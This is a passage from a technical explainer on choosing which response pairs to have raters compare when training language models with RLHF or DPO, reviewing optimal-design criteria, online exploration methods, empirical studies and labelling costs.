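where π is the trained model's distribution over responses, π₀ is the starting model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The survey by Liu and colleagues explains that without the penalty, the trained model may drift far from the starting model and exploit errors in the reward. For each prompt, the best model under this objective writes response y with probability

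π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

More precise reward weights help only if they bring the trained model closer to π*.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

If the developers optimise J perfectly but use a reward with small errors, the shortfall in J is approximately 1/(2β) times the variance of those errors across the responses that π* would write. An error in the score gap between two responses therefore counts in proportion to the probability that two draws from the trained model would produce that pair. A large error about two responses that the model almost never writes barely reduces J. The D-optimal rule, by contrast, gives a proportional gain in precision the same weight in every direction.

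In one example, three responses have nearly equal rewards, and the best model would write A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The D-optimal design splits the questions equally among the three pairs. The design that minimises the expected shortfall gives 74% to A–B and 13% to each of the other pairs, and the D-optimal design needs 37% more answers to match it. A design that asks about pairs in proportion to how often the model would write them puts 92% of the questions on A–B. It also needs 37% more answers, because it leaves C's score very uncertain.

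### Choosing pairs for the final model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, turn this idea into a general selection rule for DPO. They choose the shares of the questions to minimise

tr(C Σ⁻¹).

If the model's log-probabilities are linear in the features, Σ is β² times the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons asked, and C is the covariance of the features across the responses the model is likely to write. The trace is a sum of variances, weighted by how much each direction affects the model's output. If C were the identity matrix, the trace would be the A-criterion without the predicted odds. But changing the units of the features rescales C and Σ together, so the units do not affect which comparisons are chosen, whereas they can with the ordinary A-criterion.

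Σ omits the factor p(1 − p), so the rule cannot favour comparisons where p is near 1/2. C depends on the best model, which is unknown, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. The whole design is therefore fixed before any rater answers a question.

*Choosing Which Comparisons to Ask* proves that for large enough n, with high probability, the shortfall in J is at most a constant times tr(C Σ⁻¹)/n. It also proves that no estimator's shortfall, averaged over a prior on the true parameter, can be below a smaller constant times the same quantity. Both bounds are proportional to tr(C Σ⁻¹)/n, but their constants may differ greatly, so a design with half the trace will not necessarily produce a better model. One lower limit in the proof contains the factor (e^(−2α)/d)², where α bounds the model's scores and d is the number of responses per prompt. With α = 3 and d = 8, this is about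 one ten-millionth. Using the starting model in place of the best one adds another factor, which depends on how far apart their parameters are. The theorems also assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some parameter value gives exactly the best model.

In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, the design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on the true parameter. Uniform sampling was less efficient, and choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the starting model did poorly.

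Two experiments trained real language models:

- **Film reviews.** GPT-2 Large learned to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In one test the design selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another it selected one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Over 30 and 80 independent runs respectively, the selected data gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than the first 175 prompts or the first two responses.
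- **Chatbot responses.** Pythia 2.8B trained on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with the human-preferred ones on 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. The selected data did better at both budgets and all three temperatures.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about two percentage points. The benchmark was the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the pool, which may have a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data from the rest. The starting model had already trained on the preferred response from every pair in the pool, but in a real project nobody would know yet which responses were preferred. Neither experiment included the D-optimal rule, so neither tested whether targeting the final model improves on it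 in practice.

### A pool that changes during training

A pool of responses written by the starting model can lack the ones that matter most later. Suppose the starting model writes a certain response 1% of the time, and that response's reward is 5β higher than every alternative's. The best model would write it 60% of the time, but 85% of 16-response pools from the starting model would omit it.

The required precision depends on β. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites optimal values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. With β = 0.02, the gap of 5β is only 0.1, and raters would prefer the better response just 52.5% of the time. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 1,600 ratings of that pair, unless other comparisons vary the same features. As training removes the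 bad responses, more of the useful comparisons are between good ones.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that this improved results and prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured the effect with Gemma 9B. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters, choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They compared four procedures:

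| Procedure | Who writes the responses | How pairs are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 answers | At random |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 answers | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 answers | Greatest disagreement within an ensemble, from 16 responses |

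The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 answers to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, since online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues had to add a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal, because earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches.

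They project that a million answers would match a billion under offline training. They fit a two-parameter curve to each procedure and extend the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of answers tested, so the evidence for this thousandfold reduction is much weaker than for the tenfold one.

### Looking for information or for good responses

Choosing comparisons for the information they provide can mean asking about responses that the trained model will rarely write. Suppose every reward model in an ensemble scores responses A and B about four points above C and D. Half the models score A 0.2 points above B, and the other half do the reverse. They disagree more about the poor responses, with half scoring C two points above D and half the reverse. The predicted chance that C beats D is therefore 88% or 12%, depending on the model, while the chance that A beats B is 55% or 45%. A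 rule that maximises disagreement selects C and D, although the trained model will mostly write A or B. The answer would still be useful if the features that distinguish C from D also distinguish good responses to other prompts.

Double Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one ensemble member at random and taking the response it scores highest, then drawing more members until one scores a different response highest. In the example, it selects A and B for comparison.

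*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules using Gemini Nano, a small language model, which wrote 100 candidate responses per prompt. A simulated rater based on Gemini Pro answered 32 questions per round. The language model never changed. The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 100 new responses.

Over five runs, the rule based on disagreement did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. With about 3,000 answers, double Thompson sampling reached the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. A rule that favoured high predicted rewards without measuring uncertainty was the best of those using a single reward model, but it also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. So it helps to look for good responses, provided the rule also accounts for how uncertain their rewards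 are.

Gleave and Irving may have found no benefit because their uncertainty estimates were poor, as their ensemble members were probably too similar. To keep the members different, Dwaracherla and colleagues pulled each one towards its own random starting weights. The resulting ensemble predicted single answers about as well as one network, but it was much better at predicting two answers jointly, which requires estimating how one answer should change the prediction of the other.

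Asghari and colleagues nevertheless returned to maximising disagreement in 2026. They drew candidate responses from the model being trained, which probably made the rule less wasteful because the model writes fewer poor responses as it improves. For a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, the rule paired "positive" with "Neutral". The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

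Many methods seek high rewards by following the principle of optimism, which treats uncertain responses as if they were good so that the model will try them. Li and Yan show that this can also fail, using an example with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The model may come to favour the two poor responses because it has never compared either with the good one. It then draws both responses in each comparison from its own output, so it keeps comparing the poor ones with each other and learns nothing about how much better the good one is. If the maximum possible reward is 10β, this lasts for about 11,000 rounds with a probability of at least 16%.

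Always comparing new responses with the starting model's output also fails when that output is bad, because the new response nearly always wins and the answer is uninformative. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current model with one from the previous version. For a fixed set of responses to a single prompt, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly like √T when β is small.

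The measured savings vary widely:

| Study | Baseline | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Random pairs | About a third fewer answers on film reviews |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs, fixed language model | About 90% fewer answers at the highest level compared |
| Asghari and colleagues | Random pairs from the starting model | Over 90% fewer answers, partly from online training |
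| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs, online training | No consistent saving |

Machines answered the comparisons in all four studies, and in the two with the largest savings the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested did no better than random selection, possibly because it has no ensemble to measure uncertainty about the reward.

A model can also have a high win rate after becoming less accurate on other tasks. When the rater was a small, weak reward model, some of the models that Oh and colleagues trained won more than 90% of comparisons, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Active selection sometimes prevented such losses. For Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with active selection. The standard deviation for random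 pairs was 14 points, so the average reflects a collapse in some runs more than a similar decline in all of them.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Christiano and colleagues were already choosing comparisons adaptively in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. An ensemble of reward models predicted the winners of many candidate pairs, and the software showed contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The researchers called this selection rule a crude approximation and found, by removing it, that it had made performance worse in some tasks. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a later dissertation, investigated these mixed results and found that the benefit over random selection depended strongly on the environment and the task.

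Laboratories have since disclosed little about how they choose comparisons for the models they release. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), the developers of Claude and the Llama models collected preferences in rounds, using the updated model to write new responses. But the paper describes the standard way of generating pairs as passive, because it relies only on the language model's randomness. Data collected in rounds are adaptive even without a selection rule, because earlier preferences shape the model that writes the next pairs.

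The two Google DeepMind papers give more detail but report research with simulated raters. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for training, and say they do not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They do not say whether Google selects comparisons this way for its own products.

### The costs of adapting

Waiting for answers is a serious obstacle with human raters. Collecting 20,000 answers in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds. A simulated rater answers immediately, but people taking a day per batch would need ten months. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call feedback in every round impractical, so they delay each update to let many raters work in parallel. Han and colleagues avoid the wait by fixing the design in advance, but they then cannot adapt it to the answers or to the model's new outputs.

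Comparisons chosen for one model can also be inefficient for a later model trained with the same data. In the example with three responses, suppose the later model would write C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The dataset with 74% of its questions on A–B would then need about twice as many answers as an equal split to give that model the same expected shortfall. The D-optimal design is less efficient for the first model but better suited to a later one whose outputs nobody can predict. If the preference model is wrong, the earlier choice of comparisons also affects which reward the later model learns.

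None of the experiments above trained a later model on data selected for an earlier one, so the size of this drawback in practice is unknown. Randomly chosen comparisons also become less useful as the language model changes. Manning's *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, lists the need for comparisons of the current model's own outputs as one of the two main challenges in collecting preferences. The other is cost and operational complexity.

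Selecting comparisons saves even less money when AI answers them, because each answer costs 1 to 2 cents instead of $1.30. The 256 answers that Muldrew and colleagues saved on film reviews would cost about $333 from people but only $3 to $5 from AI. Labelling all 160,800 pairs in the pool that Han and colleagues used would cost about $209,000 with people and $1,600 to $3,200 with AI. At the AI price, a developer can label everything, although more answers from the same AI rater will not correct its systematic errors.

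Selection may then be most useful for deciding which comparisons to send to an expensive rater. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) has an ensemble of reward models vote for the best of 20 responses to each prompt. If the votes are divided, the system sends a pair of responses to the rater, and if they largely agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The ensemble's labels train only the language model, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its mistakes. The system also discards pairs that most members score as nearly even, since labels for those pairs are mostly noise.

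In tests with two small language models and three runs each, AERO reached higher win rates than three other online methods for the same number of costly answers, though its lead over the next-best method was small on one of the models. A reward model gave the costly answers and also judged the results, so the experiment does not show how well AERO would choose questions for people.
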